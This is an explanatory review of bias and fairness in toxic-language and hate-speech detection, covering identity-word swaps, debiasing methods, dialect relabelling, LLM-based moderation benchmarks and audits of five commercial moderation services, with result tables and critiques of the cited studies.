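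The annotators of the 2018 collection had the same difficulty as the classifier, since they saw only the text of each tweet. In *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted 558 tweets in that collection with a form of the N-word that they describe as friendly among Black speakers. Of these, 541 were labelled toxic and 17 were not, but probably more than 17 were friendly. If annotators labelled many friendly uses as toxic, flagging those tweets counts as correctly detecting abuse, and the measured false-alarm rate leaves out most of the friendly uses.

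### Swapping the group word

One way to find out whether a classifier is reacting to a group's name is to replace the name and leave everything else unchanged. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. They measured the problem for a comment *x* as the average of

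|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|,

where *f* is the classifier's score and *x*′ is a version of the comment with a different identity word.

Two sentences that differ only in the identity word should not always get the same toxicity score. "That's so gay" uses the identity word as an insult, but "That's so straight" is not a familiar insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group. Many group-specific patterns are asymmetric in this way. For example, a threat about ovens loses its meaning if "Christians" replaces "Jews".

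Garg and colleagues expected asymmetry to be less common among harmless comments, because most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless. There are exceptions, such as changing "black power" to "white power". They compared three remedies:

- Blindness replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments with the original labels.
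- Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty, λ|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|, to the loss, where *g* is the score before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1.

The models are small convolutional networks trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested mainly on comments from another forum. All figures in the table are percentage points, and lower is better. The last two columns give the average difference between pairs of identity words.

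| Method | Score gap after swaps, harmless comments | Score gap, identity words not used in training | Difference in false-alarm rates | Difference in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Blindness | 0 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Augmentation | 12.7 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 11.2 |

Blindness and pairing almost eliminated the gap for identity words on the training list but did little for other words. They also made false-alarm rates more equal but recall less equal. Overall AUC did not reflect this trade-off, staying between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

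Blindness removes the gap partly by creating false alarms for other groups. It lowered the toxicity score for "Some people are gay" from 98 to 61 percent but raised the score for "Some people are straight" from 2 to 61 percent. With pairing, both sentences scored 14 percent.

The classifier with pairing missed 83 toxic comments containing identity words that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary classifier had missed. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the 83 (27 comments) had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that the particular group mattered, compared with none of the 20. Pairing also lowered recall for other reasons, since the remaining 56 missed comments were not judged to have one.

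Garg and colleagues tried to protect these cases by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 24.1 points to 2.9. This happened because training had given the different identity words very similar representations, which the classifier also used for toxic comments. Beutel and colleagues' idea of training the adversary only on harmless content could have the same problem. The classifier might still recognize a slur that rarely appears in harmless posts, but it might lose the distinct meaning of a common word like "gay".

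Automatic swaps can also produce nonsense. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that keeps a swapped sentence only if GPT-2, a language model, assigns it at least as high a probability as the original. This should exclude some asymmetric swaps. In "all Moroccans should go back to their country", for example, the filter should accept "Turks", another minority that often hears this in the Netherlands, but not "Germans". But it also accepted ungrammatical Dutch and a swap that changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young". A dictionary that replaced nouns with nouns and adjectives with adjectives worked better, though it still changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina". Training on either set of swaps raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.79, so imperfect swaps can still improve detection.

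### Debiasing with the same labels

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested whether general methods for removing shortcuts from language classifiers would work on the 2018 collection. They sorted suspect words into neutral names for minorities, possibly offensive names (slurs, including reclaimed ones) and swear words that don't refer to a group.

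One method, LMixin, trains the full classifier together with a simple model whose only input is the suspect words. The simple model accounts for whatever those words predict on their own, so the full classifier is less likely to learn those associations. Developers discard the simple model after training. Another method, DataMaps, trains the classifier on only the third of the tweets that were hardest for an earlier model to classify, on the theory that easy examples encourage shortcuts.

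Two later papers used the same data and word lists. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, trained a generator that selects which words of a tweet to keep. Two predictors then classify the tweet from those words. One of them also receives the tweet's "environment", meaning which kind of suspect word it contains, if any. The generator minimizes

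L<sub>words</sub> + L<sub>reg</sub> + λ max(0, L<sub>words</sub> − L<sub>words+environment</sub>),

where L<sub>reg</sub> encourages it to keep a few short stretches of text. If knowing the environment improves the prediction, the selected words must mean different things in different environments, and the penalty pushes the generator to choose others.

This form of invariance is less likely to discard slurs than an adversary that hides the target. If the environments were target groups, a slur used against only one group would pass the test, because knowing the group adds no information once the slur is visible. "Oven" would fail because its meaning depends on the target, unless the generator also kept the word that names the target.

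Lu and colleagues argue that most methods discard useful evidence along with the misleading kind. They call a suspect word's effect misleading when it acts without any context and useful when it acts in combination with the rest of the sentence. Their classifier has three branches, which read the suspect words alone, the whole tweet, and the two combined. At test time, it computes

final score = score from all three branches − score from the suspect words alone.

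The second score replaces the outputs of the other two branches with constants. A swear word should then lose most of its influence in a friendly sentence but keep it when it is part of a threat.

The table compares the methods, with results in percent. RoBERTa-large and RoBERTa-base are two sizes of the same encoder, so the fair baseline for each method is ordinary training of the same-size model.

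| Encoder and method | F1, all tweets | F1, tweets with neutral names | False alarms, neutral names | False alarms, slurs | False alarms, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary training | 92.3 | 89.8 | 10.2 | 85.7 | 64.7 |
| Large, LMixin with all suspect words | 86.9 | 85.5 | 11.2 | 71.4 | 44.6 |
| Large, DataMaps, hardest third | 92.6 | 89.5 | 6.3 | 85.7 | 62.0 |
| Large, Lu and colleagues | 92.1 | 86.7 | 3.8 | 78.6 | 58.5 |
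| Base, ordinary training | 91.7 | 90.1 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 |
| Base, suspect words deleted | 90.9 | 86.0 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 |
| Base, invariant rationalization | 91.0 | 85.5 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 |

Deleting the suspect words more than doubled false alarms on tweets with neutral names. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the classifier then relies on other words that carry the bias, since no list can cover them all. Invariant rationalization and the method from Lu and colleagues each cut these false alarms by more than half, with almost no loss in overall F1.

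On tweets with neutral names, however, F1 fell by 3 to 5 points with both methods. When false alarms also fall, F1 can fall only if the classifier catches fewer toxic tweets, so some of the evidence these methods removed was useful. Chuang and colleagues suggest that chance and labelling errors in a small sample may explain the drop, but similar drops in two separate experiments make chance less likely. When one user tweeted a threat to beat an ex-partner, invariant rationalization discarded the offensive words and missed the threat, while Lu and colleagues' method caught it.

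No method greatly reduced false alarms on slurs. Ordinary training with the large encoder wrongly flagged 86 percent of harmless tweets in this category, and the best result in the table is 71 percent. Even that improvement is uncertain, because the published rates imply that the test set has only about 14 harmless tweets with such words. A fall from 86 to 71 percent therefore means 10 false alarms instead of 12. The other roughly 539 tweets in the category are labeled toxic, so flagging every tweet in the category would give an F1 score of 98.7. The ordinary classifier scored 98.8, so learning to recognize harmless uses of slurs could improve its score very little on this data.

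### Changing the labels

Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the labels for African American English. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite tweets in this dialect that were labelled toxic into White-aligned English. If a classifier classed the rewritten tweet as harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. In a sample of 50, the researchers agreed with 84 percent of the changes on average.

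The table compares a classifier trained on the new labels with two from the earlier experiment. The last two columns are based on tweets by people who had reported their race.

| Training | False alarms, African American English | Tweets flagged, white authors | Tweets flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| DataMaps, hardest third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
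| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Correcting the labels reduced false alarms most and narrowed the gap between the two groups of authors from 5.4 to 3.7 points. DataMaps lowered the rates for both groups but hardly changed the gap. F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6 with the corrected labels, but the test labels still contained the old errors, so part of that drop may come from correct predictions that were counted as errors.

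The rewriting sometimes removed a reclaimed slur. In one example, GPT-3 replaced a form of the N-word with "guy", and the tweet's label changed to harmless. This is reasonable when the word means "guy", but the same substitution would erase a real insult. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in real systems and recommend recruiting people who speak the dialect to write the translations and label the tweets. They report no slur results for the classifier trained on corrected labels, so how it handles reclaimed slurs is unknown.

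### Equal accuracy as a training goal

*Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) trains classifiers to be equally accurate for both dialects without changing the labels. Its fairness loss is the squared difference between the two dialects' losses, each weighted to offset the rarity of one label. A weight α sets the balance between overall accuracy (α = 1) and equal accuracy (α = 0). The method finds the range of compromises at which neither goal can improve without harming the other, and lets the people who use the system choose among them.

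They used the 2017 collection and merged "hateful" and "offensive" into one toxic label. The table gives BERT's results in percent. "Standard" covers every tweet that the software did not confidently assign to African American English.

| α | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, African American English | False alarms, standard | False alarms, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
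| 1 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 88.1 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 90.6 | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| 0 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 7.3 | 8.8 |

Equalizing accuracy across standard English and African American English lowered BERT's overall score by only half a point. Two older kinds of network lost more than 2 points each, and their accuracy evened out mostly because they got worse on standard English. One of them, a convolutional network, lost 4.6 points on standard English and gained only 0.9 on African American English.

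The false-alarm rate for African American English also fell, from 13.3 to 8.8 percent, but this accounts for very little of the gain in accuracy. Only about 33 of every 1,000 tweets in the dialect are labelled harmless in this collection, so the lower rate means one or two fewer false alarms per 1,000 tweets. The classifier became more accurate on the dialect mainly by flagging more tweets, which reduced the number of toxic-labelled tweets it missed by about 32 per 1,000.

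That would be better protection from abuse if those labels were sound, but many of them may come from annotators who didn't recognize the dialect. Equal accuracy then rewards the classifier for reproducing their mistakes. Flagging every tweet in the dialect would have been 97 percent accurate. Sap and colleagues' classifier for the same collection came close, with 94.3 percent accuracy on African American English compared with 87.5 percent on White-aligned English, even though it wrongly called nearly half of the non-offensive tweets in African American English offensive. Kovatchev and colleagues suggest that a similar loss could balance false-alarm rates instead, which would better serve the people who write the tweets.

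### A comparison from 2025

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared several debiasing methods on comments from Civil Comments that mention race, gender or religion. Averaged across the three categories, BERT's scores changed least with counterfactual augmentation when the group mentioned was swapped. This was mainly due to the result on race, where the method also widened other gaps between groups. Figures in the table are in percentage points, and lower is better.

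| Method | Score change, race | Score change, gender | Score change, religion | False-alarm gap, Black and white | Miss-rate gap, Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Equal numbers per group | 3.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 10.5 |
| Equal numbers per group and label | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 18.5 |
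| Causal debiasing | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 8.0 |

Augmentation had barely reduced the score gap in Garg and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their small networks lacked BERT's general language training. The wider gaps in error rates are less surprising, because comments about Black and white people differ in more than the group's name. A classifier unaffected by the name can still do worse on one set. Augmentation also gives every swapped copy the original label, even when the comment's toxicity depended on the group. Accuracy on comments about race fell from 78.4 to 76.8 percent.

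Wang and colleagues left out comments with slurs or derogatory names because they considered such words reasonable evidence of toxicity. Their ranking of methods therefore applies to neutral identity words and might differ for reclaimed slurs.

Researchers also tested whether explanations of a classifier's decisions could expose bias. One technique, occlusion, removes a word and measures how much the score changes. The more a BERT prediction depended on an identity word by this measure, the more it tended to change when another group's name replaced that word. Penalizing this dependence during training helped reduce bias. But explanations did not reliably identify the fairest of several trained models.

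## Language models and commercial moderation tools

A general language model can classify a post as toxic or score its toxicity without extra training. A developer writes a prompt containing the post and either a definition of toxic language or a platform's full written policy, and the model returns a label or a score. The developer still has to decide how the model should treat group membership, even though this setup has no adversary to hide the target group and no separate branch for each group. For "dese women can't drive", the developer could instruct the model to ignore whom the post is about, or to consider whether it repeats a stereotype about women. Without either instruction, the result depends on the model's training.

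### Judging posts from a written definition

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a mid-sized OpenAI model, the United Nations definition of hate speech, some examples and a warning that profanity alone isn't hate. They then had it label HateBenchSet, a collection of about 7,800 texts on 34 social groups that language models had written and people had already labelled.

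GPT-5-mini matched the human labels on 86.4 percent of the texts. Its F1 score for hate was 86.5, about the same as the best score reported for a trained detector in the original HateBench study (86.4). It mislabeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless.

The model used the same definition for every group, but its F1 score was about 75 for texts about Asian people, 76 for texts about Black people, and 96 for texts about Christians. F1 tends to be higher when more of the texts are hateful, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, wording a policy the same way for every group doesn't guarantee equally good decisions.

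### Difference awareness

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models too often treats any difference between groups as bias. They define "difference awareness" as a model's ability to treat groups differently where the facts or the stated values call for it. For example, a model's answers should reflect that the military draft in the United States applies only to men.

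According to one review, 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models reward a model for ignoring groups. The review lists the 32 as separate tests from 30 papers, two of which contain two tests each. Only three tests both required a model to recognize differences between groups and made the right answer clear. The review left out hate speech detection because narrower predictive models often do that job, so its counts do not cover toxicity benchmarks.

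Wang and colleagues then built eight benchmarks of their own, with 16,000 questions in total. Four test facts and four test values.

| Topic | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Facts | Did Togo or Sierra Leone have a higher share of Christians in 2010? |
| Occupations | Facts | Which group is overrepresented among social service assistants? |
| Law | Facts | May a synagogue consider only Reform Jews for executive director? |
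| Asylum | Facts | Could Catholics or Protestants better argue that they face persecution in Mexico? |
| Harmful assumptions | Values | Is a stereotype worse when applied to a man in a wheelchair? |
| Harmful phrases | Values | Is a joke about poverty worse when it is about Africans or Europeans? |
| Affirmative action | Values | Should there be more effort to recruit Black or White management analysts? |
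| Cultural appropriation | Values | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest? |

Each benchmark has 1,000 questions whose correct answer singles out one group and 1,000 whose correct answer treats both groups the same. The model can choose either group or "no difference".

| Correct answer | Model chooses group 1 | Model chooses group 2 | Model chooses "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|
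| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| No difference | D | E | F |

The letters stand for the number of answers of each kind. The two metrics are

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E).

DiffAware, like recall, is the share of real differences that the model identifies correctly. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) is roughly like precision, because it falls when the model separates groups that it should treat the same. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions with a real difference and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of 1,000 questions without one. Its DiffAware is 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always picked the right group when there was one, but never answered "no difference", would have a DiffAware of 1 and a CtxtAware of 0.5. Random guessing gives one third on both.

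In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o looked fairest on two older benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Models that did better on a general knowledge test also had higher CtxtAware scores, but not higher DiffAware scores.

### Debiasing prompts that backfire

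The researchers also added four debiasing instructions from earlier work to the prompts of three larger models. One read, "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The instructions lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, most of all on questions about values. Some factual answers changed from right to wrong. After the instruction was added, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

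Prompts that encouraged the models to recognize differences raised DiffAware on the questions about values but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to distinguish between groups that they should have treated the same. Changing the instruction therefore reduced one kind of error while increasing another, much as moving a classifier's threshold does.

In moderation, an instruction to avoid stereotypes is ambiguous. The developer may mean that the model shouldn't assume a post about Muslims is hostile, but the model may interpret the instruction to mean that it shouldn't recognize "terrorist" as an anti-Muslim stereotype. Wang and colleagues' results make this a reasonable concern, though the researchers didn't measure whether debiasing prompts cause models to miss more abuse.

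### Comparing the harm of two statements

The benchmarks on harmful assumptions and harmful phrases come closest to toxicity detection. The harmful assumptions benchmark adapts BBQ, an existing set of questions about stereotypes. In one scenario, two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and someone asks who was unable to understand the discussion. The model must choose the answer that would be the more harmful assumption. The benchmark's correct answer is the man in the wheelchair, because assuming that he couldn't understand matches a stereotype about disabled people.

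For the second benchmark, Wang and colleagues took offensive phrases from the Social Bias Frames dataset and had GPT-4o-mini replace the targeted group with a dominant group. One pair consists of the same joke about taking loans to buy food, told about Africans and about Europeans. The benchmark counts the version about Africans as more harmful because it reinforces a stereotype about a marginalized group.

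People who think that equal insults deserve equal treatment will reject these answers. Wang and colleagues respond that users can choose the benchmarks that match their values, and that knowing how a model behaves is useful even to someone who disagrees with the standard. They also point out that moderators usually have to decide more than whether to remove a post. Relative harm matters when moderators decide how far to escalate a case and how much human oversight it needs.

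The phrase benchmark leaves out much of the language most specific to one group. The researchers removed phrases with words that have no comparable substitute, such as "Hitler" and the N-word. They also excluded phrases from the 2017 and 2018 Twitter collections used in the dialect experiments, because these were likely to contain slurs with no counterpart for another group. None of the eight benchmarks covers reclaimed slurs.

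In the phrase benchmark, the questions whose correct answer is "no difference" are also easy. They pair two harmless sentences, such as short descriptions of two entertainers, so a model can answer correctly by classifying both as inoffensive. These questions don't test whether the model treats insults against different groups as equally harmful. A high CtxtAware score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about abuse.

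### Equal treatment as a shortcut

A model with a low DiffAware score may still be able to recognize differences between groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models replace a hard question with an easier one. To answer correctly, a model has to decide whether group membership matters and then what follows from it. If it has to do both at once, it may treat everyone the same instead.

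A two-stage prompt was tested on the four benchmarks about values. The model first receives two of the philosopher John Rawls's principles, one about equal liberties and one about inequalities that benefit the least advantaged. It decides whether group membership is relevant and answers "liberty" or "difference". It then answers the original question. The ten models tested ranged from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

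The two-stage prompt had the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with direct answers, requests to reconsider, definitions of the principles alone, and a prompt with two solved examples from the same benchmark. The table shows the published results averaged over the ten models, in percent. Accuracy is calculated over all 2,000 questions.

| Benchmark | DiffAware, direct | DiffAware, two-stage | CtxtAware, direct | CtxtAware, two-stage | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, two-stage |
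|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33 | 52 | 39 | 48 | 29 | 40 |
| Harmful phrases | 24 | 53 | 87 | 85 | 60 | 72 |
| Affirmative action | 57 | 85 | 61 | 54 | 55 | 55 |
| Cultural appropriation | 43 | 54 | 81 | 72 | 65 | 64 |

On affirmative action and cultural appropriation, the models correctly identified more differences but also incorrectly identified more, so accuracy hardly changed. On the two harm comparisons, accuracy rose by 11 or 12 points. Larger models also improved. On harmful phrases, DiffAware rose from 13 to 65 percent for GLM-5.1, from 50 to 79 for Kimi K2.6 and from 27 to 44 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen3 8B was the exception, falling from 20 to 8 percent.

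It is less clear that the models improved because they made the first decision well. On harmful phrases, seven of the ten models answered "difference" at least 98 percent of the time, although that answer was correct only half the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have started taking the shortcut at the first stage instead.

They also replaced each model's first answer with the correct label or its opposite. On harmful phrases, average DiffAware was 53 percent with the correct label and 49 percent with the wrong one, compared with 24 percent for direct answers, so most of the gain didn't depend on getting the first answer right. Supplying the definitions alone, or asking the model to reconsider, left the average at 22 or 23 percent, so neither explains the gain. The final prompt also told the model to use its own judgement, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect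 of that wording.

Zhang and colleagues found better evidence for a default towards equal treatment by examining neurons in seven of the models. They identified neurons that became more active when the prompt contained one label rather than the other, then switched off 100 of them in each layer and tested the models on the affirmative action questions. Switching off the neurons associated with "difference" lowered DiffAware by 14 points, and switching off those associated with equal treatment lowered accuracy on the "no difference" questions by 20 points. Switching off random neurons changed the results by less than 2 points. When the models answered directly, six of the seven leaned towards equal treatment in more than 70 percent of scenarios.

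A moderation prompt could use the same two steps, telling the model to decide first whether it matters whom a post is about and then whether the post is toxic. The harm comparisons make this worth trying, but choosing the worse of two phrases is easier than deciding whether a single post breaks a rule.

### Making the scores equal

*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method called FairToT. It inserts the names of different groups into the same sentence and asks a language model how likely each version is to be implicit hate speech, which conveys contempt without slurs or open threats. Ren, Luo and colleagues count differences between the scores as unfairness, as Garg and colleagues did for trained classifiers.

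For a sentence with *K* versions, let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the score when a blank replaces the group's name and *p*<sub>*k*</sub> the score with group *k*. The sentence-level measure is

*V* = Var(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*K*</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>).

A second measure, *E*, captures how much the effect of naming a group varies from one sentence to another, averaged over the groups. The method combines them into a risk score,

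*R* = 0.5 × min(*V*, 0.25)/0.25 + 0.5 × *E*,

and asks the model to score the sentence again if *R* is at least 0.35. The new prompt tells the model to check that the versions differ only in the group's name, judge the message without regard to the group, and then assign scores no more than 0.02 apart.

In their example, the statement that a group "should not be allowed to live here" first scores 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for White people and 0.82 for immigrants. After the second round, the scores are 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. By the published formula, however, the original scores would add only about 0.01 to *R*. The second measure would have to be extremely large for *R* to reach the threshold, so this example would probably not trigger the correction.

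Ren and colleagues report smaller gaps between groups and stable predictions on three datasets. The smaller gaps are expected, since the prompt includes an instruction to produce nearly equal scores. They show that the model follows this instruction, but determining whether it detects hate better requires a comparison with human labels.

Equal scores can also leave a group with less protection. A platform that flags posts scoring above 0.8 would flag the original statements about Black people and immigrants, but none of the three statements after the correction. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all three before and after the correction.

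That second case shows how FairToT could be compatible with the harm comparisons. A platform could remove all three statements under the same rule and still send the one about Black people to a senior moderator first. The approaches conflict when the score sets the order of review, or when the threshold falls between the scores. They also conflict over statements that are abusive only when about a particular group, such as a threat about ovens aimed at Jews.

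### Taking the target group's view

Persona-based detectors, developed in 2025, deliberately take group membership into account. The prompt instructs the model to assess a post as a particular kind of person would, such as a member of the group the post is about. Disagreements between annotators in ModelCitizens suggest that the choice of viewpoint could change many decisions.

Like the group-specific branches, this approach requires someone to identify the target first. It also relies on the model's impression of how members of a group react, which may be a stereotype. And a single persona hides disagreement within the group. Gay readers will disagree about whether a joke with a reclaimed slur is harmless, so asking for "the gay perspective" doesn't settle whether to flag it.

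### Five commercial services

Many websites buy moderation from a technology company instead of writing their own prompts. They send each post to the company's service, receive scores for several kinds of harmful content, and decide how to act on the scores. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five of these services in *Lost in Moderation*, sending more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They could see the scores but not the models that produced them.

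The table gives percentage error rates for three of their four datasets. "Social Bias" is the collection Wang and colleagues took their offensive phrases from, and much of its abuse is implicit.

| Service | Civil Comments, false alarms | Civil Comments, missed | HateXplain, false alarms | HateXplain, missed | Social Bias, false alarms | Social Bias, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 | 8.1 | 44.2 | 20.0 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
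| Google Natural Language | 58.4 | 1.8 | 76.8 | 4.0 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4 | 28.1 | 61.2 | 10.3 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 | 25.6 | 41.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 | 20.9 | 42.3 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 55.0 |

No service did well on every dataset. Perspective had very few false alarms on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw, the Google company that develops Perspective, also published that dataset. Perspective missed more than half of the hateful texts in the Social Bias collection and three quarters of those in ToxiGen, the fourth dataset, which consists of machine-generated and mostly implicit hate.

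The tests used roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, which makes the services look more precise than they would be on a typical website. If one comment in ten were toxic, about 42 percent of Amazon's flags would be false alarms even at its error rates on Civil Comments.

Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 flags were false alarms. A setting this strict might suit a site where people review every flag. But Hartmann and colleagues warn that moderators may trust the scores too much, and that automatic removal would take down a lot of harmless speech.

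### Group names flagged, coded abuse missed

The auditors swapped neutral group names in otherwise identical sentences to find out what caused the errors. Most names for minorities raised the hate score compared with the name of a dominant group. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader "LGBTQ+" label. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of this kind. Names for Latino people tended to lower the score slightly compared with "white". Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of hateful examples about Latino people in the training data.

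They also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision, then read about 2,000 of the errors. The table shows what percentage of each service's false alarms or missed posts fell into some of the categories they used.

| Kind of error | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: neutral or descriptive mentions of a group | 36 | 53 | 36 | 27 | 22 |
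| False alarms: replies that oppose hate | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms: reclaimed slurs | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Missed: implicit hate | 23 | 24 | 28 | 19 | 24 |
| Missed: unusual or disguised names for the target | 15 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 8 |

These are shares of the errors, so Perspective's zero for reclaimed slurs doesn't mean that it handles them well, as the sample may have contained few of them. The categories are also somewhat subjective, since the two people who assigned them reached only moderate to substantial agreement working separately.

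Still, like the trained classifiers in the earlier experiments, the services react strongly to common names for groups but often miss abuse that uses a less familiar name or none. Amazon missed some posts with altered antisemitic slurs, for example. Making the services ignore group names might reduce the false alarms, but it wouldn't help them detect these slurs.

The threshold for flagging a text also causes some misses. On the Social Bias collection, OpenAI's service ranked a hateful text above a harmless one 81 percent of the time but missed 53 percent of the hateful texts. A lower threshold would have caught more of them. Hartmann and colleagues found that most providers gave customers little guidance on choosing a threshold.

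### A doubtful result for gay people

OpenAI has since released a newer moderation model, omni-moderation. On HateBenchSet, Becker and colleagues measured an F1 score of 83.8 for both the new model and the old one, and 81.9 for Perspective.

Perspective's result for texts about gay people looked far worse. It flagged 87 hateful texts and 508 harmless ones, so only 15 percent of its flags were right. One of the harmless texts began, "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." All but one of the other detectors tested also did badly in this category.

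Becker and colleagues first suggest that the detectors react to "gay" because people have long used it as an insult. But the problem disappeared when they repeated the analysis on the original study's results, so they conclude that their own thresholds, which they had chosen to maximize each detector's F1 score, must have caused it.

That explanation doesn't fit the totals. Perspective's published precision and recall imply about 950 false alarms on the whole dataset with the new threshold, compared with about 920 in the original study. The change added only about 30 false alarms overall, so it could hardly have added hundreds in one category unless hundreds disappeared from others.

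The count is also suspicious, because Perspective supposedly flagged 595 texts in this category, but HateBenchSet averages only about 230 texts per group. Even the larger dataset that Becker and colleagues generated has just 314 texts about gay people. The category may have included texts about other groups, or the analysis may have counted some texts more than once. Hartmann and colleagues' word swaps are better evidence that commercial services overreact to the word "gay", because the sentences differ only in the swapped word.
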